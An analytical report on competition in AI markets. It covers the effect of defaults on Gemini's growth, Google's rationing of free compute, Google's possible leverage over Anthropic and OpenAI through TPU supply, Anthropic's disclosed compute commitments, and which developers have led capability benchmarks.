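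One explanation for the strength of defaults is that people never find out what the alternative is like. Google spends $26 billion a year on default positions, which helps keep its users from finding out. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise Bing's share by 39 percentage points but leave many people with a search engine they liked less, at an estimated cost of $73 per person per year.

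### How far does this carry over to chatbots?

Among chatbots, ChatGPT is the familiar product, and Gemini is in a position closer to Bing's. Google's distribution could therefore have the same effect as paying people to use Bing for two weeks. Someone who has always used ChatGPT might see Gemini's answers in Search, find them better than expected and start using the app. If so, Google can use its old monopoly to challenge a newer leader, which may be good for competition in chatbots even if it is unfair to OpenAI.

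But a chatbot default is weaker than a search default. A browser sends whatever a person types in the address bar to one search engine, and Google users in the experiment made about 98% of their searches on Google. A Gemini button on a phone doesn't stop the phone's owner from opening ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* says consumers switch between assistants, much as they do between video services. This may be changing, since MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reported in September that many had settled into routines with a preferred chatbot. Chatbots that remember past conversations could also be harder to leave than a search engine.

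The experiment covered only desktop computers, and Allcott and colleagues warn that switching may be harder on phones, where Android gives Google much of its reach. Participants also seemed fairly insensitive to the quality of search results. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. People who use a chatbot to write code or check a contract may react more strongly to bad answers.

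Another theory of defaults probably applies less well to chatbots. Hovenkamp (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, models search engines that improve as more people use them, so a default improves the product by bringing in users. Allcott and colleagues found this effect to be small in search. They estimate, under strong assumptions, that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click on a result only from 23.5% to 24.8%. And as Goldstein and Salib argue, user data has become less important for training chatbots since reinforcement learning became the main training method.

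Microsoft's Copilot is a more direct test, because Microsoft has built it into Windows and Bing. In March 2026, Copilot had 44 million American visitors across desktop and mobile, and Gemini had 30 million. But Copilot received 7% of the prompts sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, while Gemini received 23%, according to Comscore. Gemini therefore received nearly five times as many prompts per visitor as Copilot.

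The true gap is probably smaller, because those visitor counts include products in which AI is only an added feature. In a separate ranking of chatbots, Comscore counted 5 million desktop visitors for Copilot that month and 10.7 million for Gemini. With these figures, Gemini's prompts per visitor are only about 1.5 times Copilot's. Either way, Windows put Copilot in front of many people who did little with it. Weak models can't be the whole reason, because Copilot has relied heavily on the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT.

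### Did Gemini grow because its models improved?

Several facts support this explanation. Google already had Search and Android in March 2025, when Gemini received only 6% of the prompts to the three assistants Comscore then compared. Something must have changed for that share to reach 23% a year later. Pichai reported much higher engagement per user after Gemini 3 came out in late 2025. Apple, which didn't need Google's help to reach iPhone owners, called Google's technology the most capable foundation for its own models. In the YouGov survey, consumers ranked Gemini and ChatGPT as the two most accurate AI tools.

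A developer can win users without owning a search engine or a phone operating system, as Claude's growth shows. Claude's share of American prompts rose by nine percentage points in the first half of 2026, compared with 13 for Gemini. Something Inc. reasonably argues that users who chose a product are better evidence of its appeal than users who got it by default, but warns that rapid growth from a 2% share is easier than it sounds.

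The timing fits less well. Gemini gained those 13 points while its next top model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind schedule, according to a July report cited in Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). If people were choosing the best model, Gemini should have struggled during this period. However, most consumers may care more about the fast, cheap models, which Google was updating almost every month (Mehta, *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, 2026).

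Google was increasing its distribution at the same time. It expanded AI Mode worldwide in October 2025 and put AI answers on more searches. It also integrated Gemini more deeply with Android, Search and Workspace during 2025, according to Comscore. EMARKETER and TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* both attribute Gemini's gains to this network of products, but neither separates the network's effect from that of better models.

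Some of Gemini's growth in share may have had little to do with Google. TechRadar reports a spike in ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War, and some of those users presumably tried Gemini or Claude. But ChatGPT was already losing share before 2026. Apptopia figures in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) show that its share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January.

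Copilot had distribution but little use, Claude grew quickly with little distribution, and Gemini had both distribution and improving models. Three products are too few to measure how much distribution or model quality matters, but the pattern fits the search experiment, in which exposure led people to try a product but only a third of them chose to keep it. Distribution probably explains why so many people tried Gemini. Better models are the more likely reason they used it about as intensively as ChatGPT's visitors used ChatGPT.

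### What do free users cost?

Distribution brings in users faster than revenue. Every question uses compute, and Alphabet does not mention any advertising in the Gemini app in its results. Suppose 900 million people on free accounts each ask ten questions a week, and an answer costs one cent on a strong model and a fifth of a cent on a small one. A year of answers would cost $4.7 billion with the strong model and $0.9 billion with the small one.

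From 9 October 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three grades of model listed in its *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*. AI Plus subscribers kept Flash, the middle grade, but lost Pro, the strongest. Subscribers to the more expensive AI Pro and AI Ultra plans kept access to all three. When Gemini 4 Argon came out four days later, only subscribers to those two plans could use it in the app.

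In May, Google started limiting Gemini use according to how much computing power each request takes. Limits had not depended directly on this before. A long conversation, a video or a question to a stronger model now uses up more of a user's allowance, which refills every five hours until the user reaches a weekly maximum. AI Pro subscribers get four times the free allowance, and subscribers to the largest AI Ultra plan get about 80 times as much as free users.

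Google gave no reason for the October change, but a shortage of compute is a plausible explanation, since Pichai had said in July that Google was supply constrained. A post on Google's developer forum, *Are Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash now paid models*, says Google removed older models from the free tier of AI Studio, a tool for developers, to save compute for other models. But it is unclear whether the writer spoke for Google, and AI Studio is a different product.

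Rising costs alone are a less convincing reason. Pichai said that the cost of serving a unit of Gemini use fell by 78% during 2025. If costs fell as fast in the following year while daily use tripled, the total bill would fall by about a third (3 × 0.22 = 0.66). But serving free users increasingly takes up computing capacity that Google could use for paying customers. Businesses and developers were sending Google's models nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, more than four times as many as a year earlier, and their requests run on the same scarce accelerators.

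Google may also have wanted to sell subscriptions. If 1% of those 900 million free users bought AI Plus, Google would earn about $540 million a year. In the example, that is much less than the $3.8 billion it would save by giving everyone the small model, so saving compute could easily have been the stronger motive.

The cut may help to separate the effect of distribution from that of quality, because it made the free app worse without changing Gemini's place on phones and in Chrome. Most free users should stay if they came mainly because Gemini was already on their phone or in their browser, but some should leave for ChatGPT or Claude if they came for the models. Alphabet's count of a billion came with its results for the quarter that ended on 30 September, so it offers little evidence of how free users reacted to the cut.

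## What power does Google have over rivals that use its chips?

Google has to divide its accelerators between Gemini and its cloud customers, some of whom compete with Gemini. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, and it is leasing more TPUs through Broadcom. Google could hurt Claude by delivering chips late, raising their price or refusing to supply more than it has promised. But Google has kept selling TPUs to Anthropic, and OpenAI now plans to buy them too. Most of what happened in 2026 looks more like a chip shortage than an attempt to hold rivals back.

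### When would refusing a rival pay?

A supplier can foreclose a rival by refusing to sell to it. It can also keep selling but charge more or give worse service, forcing the rival to raise its own prices or offer a weaker product. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, traces the idea to work by Salop and Scheffman in the 1980s and notes later research showing that foreclosure can be profitable even if the rival could manage without the input.

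Suppose Google makes $3 in profit by supplying a block of TPUs to a rival. If it refused, the rival would lose customers, and those who switched to Gemini would be worth $2.50 to Google. Refusing would leave Google 50 cents worse off, so it supplies the rival.

Now suppose chips are scarce, and another cloud customer would take the same block at a profit of $2. Refusing the rival then costs Google only $1 and still gains it $2.50 of Gemini business, leaving it $1.50 better off. A shortage therefore gives Google a legitimate reason to turn a rival away, but also lowers the cost of doing so to win business for Gemini.

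The example leaves out the chips Gemini would need to serve its new customers. If they needed the whole block, Google would have nothing left to resell, and refusing would cost $3 again. If they needed a fraction f of it, refusing would pay when

2.50 + 2 × (1 − f) > 3, so f < 0.75

Google therefore gains only if the customers it wins need less than three quarters of the compute it withheld from the rival. That could easily happen if most of the rival's customers went to ChatGPT instead of Gemini, but then Gemini's gain would probably be less than $2.50.

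Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it would bear part of any damage it did. Suppose it held 15%, about the maximum its contract allows, and the refusal cost Anthropic's shareholders L. Refusing would pay only if

2.50 > 1 + 0.15 × L, so L < 10

A loss of more than $10 is quite possible, since a developer that runs short of compute may lose customers for years. The actual sums at stake are also large. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts all of Alphabet's holdings in private companies at about 31% of its revenue, or roughly $125 billion. At those valuations, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value could therefore cost Google up to about $12 billion.

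Google's shareholding in Anthropic is less welcome for competition between Gemini and Claude, because it gives Google slightly less reason to undercut Claude. If Gemini wins a customer who was worth $10 to Anthropic, a 15% shareholder loses $1.50 on its shares.

Google's ability to raise its prices depends on what else the customer could rent. Patel and colleagues estimate that TPU time priced at $70 would cost $100 on a GB200, so Google could have charged a large customer almost $100 before Nvidia became the cheaper choice. If no GB200s were available, that limit would not have applied.

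### What do formal models add?

In Besanson's model, one company sells access to its AI model to developers of apps, and also runs an app of its own. It chooses the price of access and the quality of service that each app gets, such as speed and reliability. The quality that an app's users experience is

Q = αq + (1 − α)e

where q is the quality of service, e is the effort the app's developer puts in, and α is the share of quality that depends on the provider. Users choose among the apps by quality and price. Developers are less likely to enter the market, or to stay with the provider, if the service is poor.

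The company gives its own app better service than its rivals get if

α × m × s₁ × (1 − s₁ + s₂) > pρη/q

The left side is the benefit of winning users, where m is the profit margin of the company's own app, s₁ is that app's market share and s₂ is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue the company loses when rivals leave. Here p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival is active, and η measures how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service.

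If α is 0.75, the margin is 1.67, and the company's app has a 40% share while two rivals have 20% each, the left side is 0.40. If the right side is 0.325, giving rivals worse service is profitable. If rivals were twice as ready to leave, the right side would be 0.65, and worse service would be unprofitable. Besanson finds that the gap in service grows with α and the company's margin, and shrinks as access becomes more expensive or rivals become readier to leave. Poor service also does indirect harm, because a developer that expects to lose users has less reason to improve its app.

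Besanson describes two other ways a company can favour its own products. Its assistant can steer users towards its other services, and it can keep its best model for selected partners. Google would be doing something similar to the second if it gave Gemini each new generation of TPUs first and offered rivals the previous one.

The paper rates Google and OpenAI as the companies with the most to gain from such practices, but some of the numbers behind that rating are judgements, and Besanson presents it as a rough comparison. The model's pricing rule also makes a company's margin depend on its market share, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A bigger limitation is that the model includes only one provider. Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips, and Besanson accepts that software for switching between providers makes discrimination less profitable. A shortage would weaken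 that protection, because customers cannot switch to a provider with no capacity available.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026 version) shows how integration can also help customers. In its two-period model, a developer charges a fee for its AI model, and a separate company, the deployer, adapts the AI model for an app. A competing AI model arrives in the second period. By then the deployer has experience with the first one, so that one is cheaper to keep adapting.

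The fee discourages the deployer from investing. If each extra use of the app brings in $1, the fee is 60 cents, and the adaptation needed to attract that use costs 50 cents, the deployer would lose 10 cents by investing, so it doesn't. If the two companies merged, the fee would disappear and the adaptation would earn 50 cents. However, Xu and colleagues assume that the merged company is committed to its own AI model, even when the newcomer would be cheaper to adapt. They find that integration raises profits and benefits consumers when experience with one model is valuable enough, but can reduce profits and harm consumers when it is not.

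Their model covers the step from AI models to apps, one stage further down the supply chain than chips, and treats the quality of the underlying models as fixed. It still suggests caution about cheap TPUs. When experience matters a great deal, the first developer charges a low fee early so that its customer will find it costly to leave later. A low TPU price today could likewise be a way to gain market power later. The strategy works less well if experience carries over to a competitor's product, as some of Anthropic's experience with several kinds of chip presumably does.

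### What has Anthropic agreed to pay?

Anthropic disclosed its main supply contracts in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The prospectus put Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google Cloud at $114.5 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). An amended version a week later raised the figure to $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

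| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How it can end or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Broadcom (lease of TPUs) | $125.2 billion, before interest | Five years | A default could make much of the rent due at once |
| Google and others (more TPU capacity) | $125–150 billion, estimated | 2028 to 2031 | The amount depends on price, delivery and deployment |
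| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same as Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Same, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions, so it cannot pressure Google by threatening to move its existing business. Only Microsoft's contract expressly lets Anthropic cancel undelivered capacity, so a late delivery by Google might leave Anthropic short of compute without releasing it from the contract.

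A signed contract, however, makes it more expensive for Google to refuse a rival. In the earlier example, refusing a rival gained Google $1.50 when chips were scarce. If Google also had to pay $2 in damages for breaking a contract, it would lose 50 cents overall. Google therefore has the most power over rivals when they need capacity it has not yet promised, as a fast-growing customer always will.

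### Why do the totals differ?

Press reports put Anthropic's commitments at between about $517 billion and $900.9 billion. The reports count different contracts at different dates, and the October prospectus left the total blank.

| Total | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $517 billion | A count of 11 months of deals before the share sale, in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* |
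| $542–567 billion | Forlini adds $417 billion of commitments to the estimate for extra TPU capacity |
| About $800 billion | Early readings of the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | The amended filing of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The amended filing of 10 November |

The $800 billion figure appears in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and in a headline in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). It is close to the sum of the main categories in the prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists $265.6 billion of purchases, $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by 30 June, and about $245 billion of obligations added later. These total about $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the sum is only a rough guide.

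Forlini says Anthropic signed for the lower total, $417 billion, on 31 December 2025, but Global Data Center Hub puts commitments at the end of that year at only $54.6 billion for purchases and $50.2 billion for leases. Most of the $417 billion must therefore have come later.

The best total for Anthropic's commitments is the latest one, $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that it covers purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and that about half falls before the end of 2030. The total probably leaves out the extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, as the 2 November filing did. Adding the estimated cost of that capacity would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

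The Google contract and the Broadcom lease together make up about 27% of the $900.9 billion, or between 36% and 38% with the extra TPU capacity. These are upper estimates because they treat everything Anthropic buys from Google as TPU capacity. Even so, Anthropic relies on Google's chips for much more than its Google contract alone would suggest.

### What does Google get as an investor?

In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic, equal to about seven months of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Google. It also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by December 2030, none of which Anthropic had drawn by the end of June. If Google buys shares alongside the public offering, the $20 billion falls by up to half. Google's holding is capped at 14.99%, but Google can waive the cap. The US Federal Trade Commission has studied such partnerships between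 cloud providers and AI developers.

Google can make further funding depend on whether Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months meets set targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded every target so far. But if Google delivered too few chips in a shortage, Anthropic would serve fewer customers and might miss a target, which would let Google postpone the funding as well. Outsiders cannot judge how likely this is, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

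Funding Anthropic gives Google little power over it. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, more than six times the funding Google could withhold. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so Google cannot use them to make Anthropic buy TPUs. Google's power comes from supplying chips that Anthropic would struggle to replace.

### Who controls a TPU after Google sells it?

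A company that rents TPUs in Google's data centres depends on Google every day for electricity, repairs and networking. If the chips are in another company's building, Google cannot simply reassign them to Gemini. Anthropic's lease with Broadcom covers chips outside Google's data centres, and it has moved some control over Claude's compute from Google to Broadcom and lenders.

The lease requires a lot of borrowing, because someone has to pay for the chips years before Claude's customers do. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the company's roughly $35 billion debt, so it would have to repay most of the lenders if Anthropic stopped paying. In late October, ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд* (2026) reported that Bank of America,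 Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley would provide $63 billion to supply Anthropic with Broadcom's chips and networking equipment.

Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the rent, by accepting notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. The rate rises to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that some defaults could make much of the remaining rent due immediately and also limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it. Anthropic acknowledges that Broadcom has a potential conflict of interest as its supplier and lender.

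Google keeps some influence over these chips because it writes much of the software that makes them run well and designs the generation that will replace them. But a rival that already has the TPUs can keep using them while it looks for another supplier, so Google would harm it much more slowly than by cutting off its access to a rented data centre.

### How well is Anthropic protected?

Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first, and that they could learn how its business works and use that knowledge to compete with it. For example, Google might infer how much growth Anthropic expects from a large order for inference chips. These warnings are weak evidence of mistreatment, because a company selling shares has good legal reasons to list every serious risk it can think of.

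Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs give Anthropic alternatives to Google's TPUs. Anthropic's own software for assigning jobs to different chips makes it easier to move work when one supplier is late or expensive. These alternatives protect Anthropic much better against losing a small part of its TPU capacity than against losing all of it. If TPUs provided a third of its compute, replacing them would mean increasing its compute from other chips by half.

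Anthropic has reduced its dependence on Google by renting computing capacity from SpaceX. Once SpaceX has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, more than twice its average minimum payment to Google. But SpaceX owns xAI, another competitor, and can leave much sooner than Google can. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, so with 90 days' notice SpaceX could take back the last of the capacity by about the end of June.

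SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by doing so. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue. But as in the earlier example, losing Anthropic would hurt SpaceX less if other companies were waiting to rent those GPUs, or if xAI badly needed them for Grok.

Anthropic's own data centres offer longer-lasting protection against Google's power. The first one under Anthropic Direct opened in 2026. Anthropic reserves buildings and power early and commits to chips later, so it can fill a new site with whichever accelerators are available and cheap at the time. Some of the power and building contracts last 20 years, but the leases on Broadcom's equipment last five, so Anthropic will have to choose new chips several times over the life of a site. Each time, it can compare Google's offer with Nvidia's or Amazon's.

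For now, Anthropic Direct reduces Anthropic's dependence on Google's cloud more than its dependence on Google's chips, because Anthropic has leased $125.2 billion worth of TPU capacity for the programme. Leasing a building does not help Anthropic much if every good accelerator is already sold.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs. In the third quarter of 2026, $5 billion of short-term compute helped push it from an operating profit to a loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company evidently could not get enough compute from its long-term suppliers in time. An ordinary shortage could explain this, because Anthropic had misjudged its growth and accelerators take months to arrive. But the loss also shows how costly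 a deliberate delay by Google could be.

### Why would OpenAI buy from Google?

OpenAI already buys Nvidia's GPUs in large numbers and has its own chip from Broadcom. In late October, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that OpenAI also planned to buy Google's TPUs. The report relied on one unnamed source, who did not give the price or quantity. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) describes the plan as part of a wider effort to add processing power quickly. If speed is the main reason, OpenAI is accepting the risk of depending partly on Google to avoid having too little compute.

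LeMagIT's *L'idée discutable d'OpenAI d'acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) reports that OpenAI partly confirmed a plan to buy TPUs from Google. OpenAI would put them in data centres dedicated to its own AI. It also hopes to resell some of the computing time, though LeMagIT doubts that this will be profitable. OpenAI's partner Oracle had already decided to offer TPUs through its own cloud.

These plans are hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping TPUs from Gemini's strongest competitors, and they would make it harder for Google to adopt such a policy later. A developer that Google turned away could try to rent TPUs from Oracle. Google would still decide how many new chips Oracle got and could try to restrict resale in the contract, so Oracle would be only a partly independent source.

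OpenAI is also Google's partner. The week before, OpenAI had announced that it would offer its most advanced models through Google Cloud, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI собралась закупать ИИ-чипы Google, чтобы меньше зависеть от Nvidia* (2026). Google can therefore earn money from customers who prefer GPT to Gemini, and would lose some of that income if it harmed OpenAI.

Google's treatment of Meta is harder to interpret, because the limits it placed on Meta's use of Gemini in June 2026 could reflect either leverage over a rival or a shortage of compute. Meta develops competing models and has its own AI assistant, so it resembles the app developers in Besanson's theory, who depend on a rival's model. But Google was short of compute that summer and had begun rationing Gemini for users of its own app in May. The limits were probably just rationing if Google treated other heavy users the same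 way, but they would look like leverage if similar companies that do not compete with Gemini got all they asked for.

### Is the dependence mutual?

Google and Anthropic need each other, but losing their contract would hurt Anthropic more. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year, or about 4% of Alphabet's revenue. If the payments are spread evenly, they make up about 23% of what Anthropic owes under its purchase and lease commitments in the year to September 2027. Alphabet could survive the loss quite easily, but Anthropic could not quickly replace that much compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a shortage could send its customers to competitors.

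The balance of power with Broadcom is much more even. Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, and KSL expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. Broadcom would therefore suffer badly if Google withheld TPUs from Anthropic. Broadcom also supplies most of Google's TPUs, so Google has a reason to avoid a quarrel with it, although Google has begun to use other design partners.

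The evidence suggests an ordinary shortage in 2026, though Google has the stronger position in its relationship with Anthropic. According to the public record, Google has mostly not used this leverage, and it has reasons for restraint. Its commitments to Anthropic run for years, and it shares in Anthropic's success. If it treated a major buyer badly, other customers would notice, and companies choosing between TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs would have to consider whether Google might one day do the same to them.

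It would be clearer evidence of leverage if Anthropic and OpenAI paid more for TPUs, or waited longer for each new generation, than customers of similar size that do not compete with Gemini, such as banks or trading firms. Google does not publish either comparison, and Anthropic has blacked out its price per pod. With the extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, Google will have more freedom to favour Gemini than it has under the contracts already in force, because the price and quantity of that capacity are still partly open.

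## Do the developers with the most compute have the best models?

Google owns the most compute, but it had the highest-scoring language model for only about six weeks between March 2023 and September 2026. OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips, led for about four fifths of that period. Anthropic, which probably had less compute than either, led for most of the rest. So owning the most compute does not guarantee the best model. But no other company led during the period, and Epoch AI estimates that these three used the most compute of any frontier developers at the end of 2025.

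### Who has led since ChatGPT?

The lengths of time above come from release dates and scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into one scale so that models that never took the same tests can be compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes another ranking, the Intelligence Index. The firm has replaced some of the index's tests several times, so scores are comparable only within one version. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 60 when Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the index in June, and 50 after another update in September.

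The table shows who led on each index. A dash means that there is no score to compare.

| From | Capabilities Index | Intelligence Index | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (126) | – | Far behind: PaLM 2 had 115 in May |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (127) | – | Behind |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o (129) | – | Close: Gemini 1.5 Pro had 127 in May |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | – | Behind |
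| September 2024 | o1-mini, then o1 (143) | – | Behind: Gemini 2.0 Flash had 135 in December |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (145) | – | First |
| April 2025 | o3, then GPT-5 and others from OpenAI (150) | – | Behind: Gemini 2.5 Pro had 146 in June |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153) | – | First |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155) | GPT-5.2 (50) | Two points behind on both |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, then GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro (162) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First on one index only |
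| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162) | Claude Fable 5 (60) | Behind: Gemini 3.5 Flash had 154 on the first index |
| September 2026 | – | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53) | Seventh at the start of the month |
| 28 October 2026 | – | Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | First |
| 9 November 2026 | – | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Behind: Carbon had 60 |

Neither index goes back to November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Despite its TPUs, Google had no public chatbot until it released Bard in early 2023. Bard began using PaLM 2 that May. The largest version of PaLM 2 scored 115, barely above GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, and 11 points below GPT-4. Google did not pass GPT-4's original score until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out.

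GPT-4 led for 352 days, and no model since has led for as long as 100. Epoch AI puts the median lead since then at about seven weeks. Some changes of leader mean very little, because the index counts any increase, however small. For example, it would be fairer to call Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro tied, since Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead in the September 2026 data but GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead in an earlier version of the same index.

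Google's standing also differed between the two indices in February 2026. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the top of the Intelligence Index, but it was 1.6 points behind GPT-5.3 Codex on the Capabilities Index. Just before that, the leading models' scores had been very close. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* gives 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro.

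Then Google went more than seven months without a new model above its Flash class. By 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX/xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points. According to Artificial Analysis, that was 12 points above Google's best Flash model and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

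### Who leads after Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra?

Gemini 4 Carbon put Google back in first place by one point in late October. 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026) gives the scores in the newest version of the index as 59 for Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Google had released Carbon only to selected users, so Claude Opus 5.5 was still the highest-scoring model that most people could use. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) found that Carbon was first in four of the index's nine tests but trailed in coding. In a test of office work, it came behind Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

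Carbon led for 12 days. Anthropic announced the next leader on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and put it five points above its predecessor, which implies a score of about 62. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, but Artificial Analysis (2026) described its gain over Carbon as small.

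Claude Fable 5.2, whose developer rents part of its compute from Google, leads this index with 65 points as of early December 2026. However, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher in robotics and in a test of scientific research, and human judges preferred its interactive 3D scenes. Fable also uses a great deal of inference compute. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists its cost as $26.54 per task, the highest of 73 models, and it took 44 minutes to finish an average task.

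### Does compute explain the order?

Google led in ownership of computing power in 2024 but did not have the top model on the Capabilities Index on any day that year. OpenAI had the use of about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 400,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI. Google owned 1.36 million by the end of 2024, more than three times as many.

The comparison is unfair to Google DeepMind, which gets only part of Google's compute. At the end of 2025 its share was equal to about 32% of everything Google owned. If the share was the same a year earlier, DeepMind had

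0.32 × 1.36 million ≈ 430,000

H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI. On this rough estimate, the two laboratories had equal compute and OpenAI had better models.

Anthropic's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that more compute produces better models. It led for 124 days in 2024, although its cloud bill that year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's.

Similar compute at the end of 2025 should also have kept Gemini and GPT close in 2026. They were close in January and again from 30 September, but in early September Gemini was 12 points behind. Compute can't explain why a gap that large opened and then closed with one release, because new data centres take months to fill and nobody has reported that Google lost chips over the summer. The timing of releases explains it much better.

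Meta is the clearest case of a company that has plenty of compute but not the best models. It owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but it has never been first on the Capabilities Index. It came close in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick was more than 11 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta's problem that spring was not a shortage of training compute. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from the same release, came out within two weeks of an update to DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model scored 6.5 points higher, although Epoch AI estimates that it took about 20% less compute to train. The best models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap equals more than five months of progress.

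Meta's case still offers some support for the importance of compute. Outside estimates suggest that around half of its chips were used to choose posts and advertisements in mid-2025, so its AI laboratory had much less compute than the company as a whole. Meta has also recovered somewhat since it gave the laboratory more. In September 2026, its Muse Spark 1.3 was five points behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index, which put Meta third among developers.

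### Can a newcomer buy its way to the frontier?

xAI's history suggests that a newcomer can get to the frontier very quickly with enough money, but may not stay there. The company started in mid-2023. By the end of 2025, its two Colossus data centres had nearly a third as much compute as OpenAI was using.

xAI's models improved just as fast. Grok-2 scored 131 on the Capabilities Index in December 2024, when the leading model scored 143. Seven months later, Grok 4 was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's o3-pro, well within the margin of error. Four weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored three points higher, and xAI has not been as close to the lead since. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 was about six points behind the leader.

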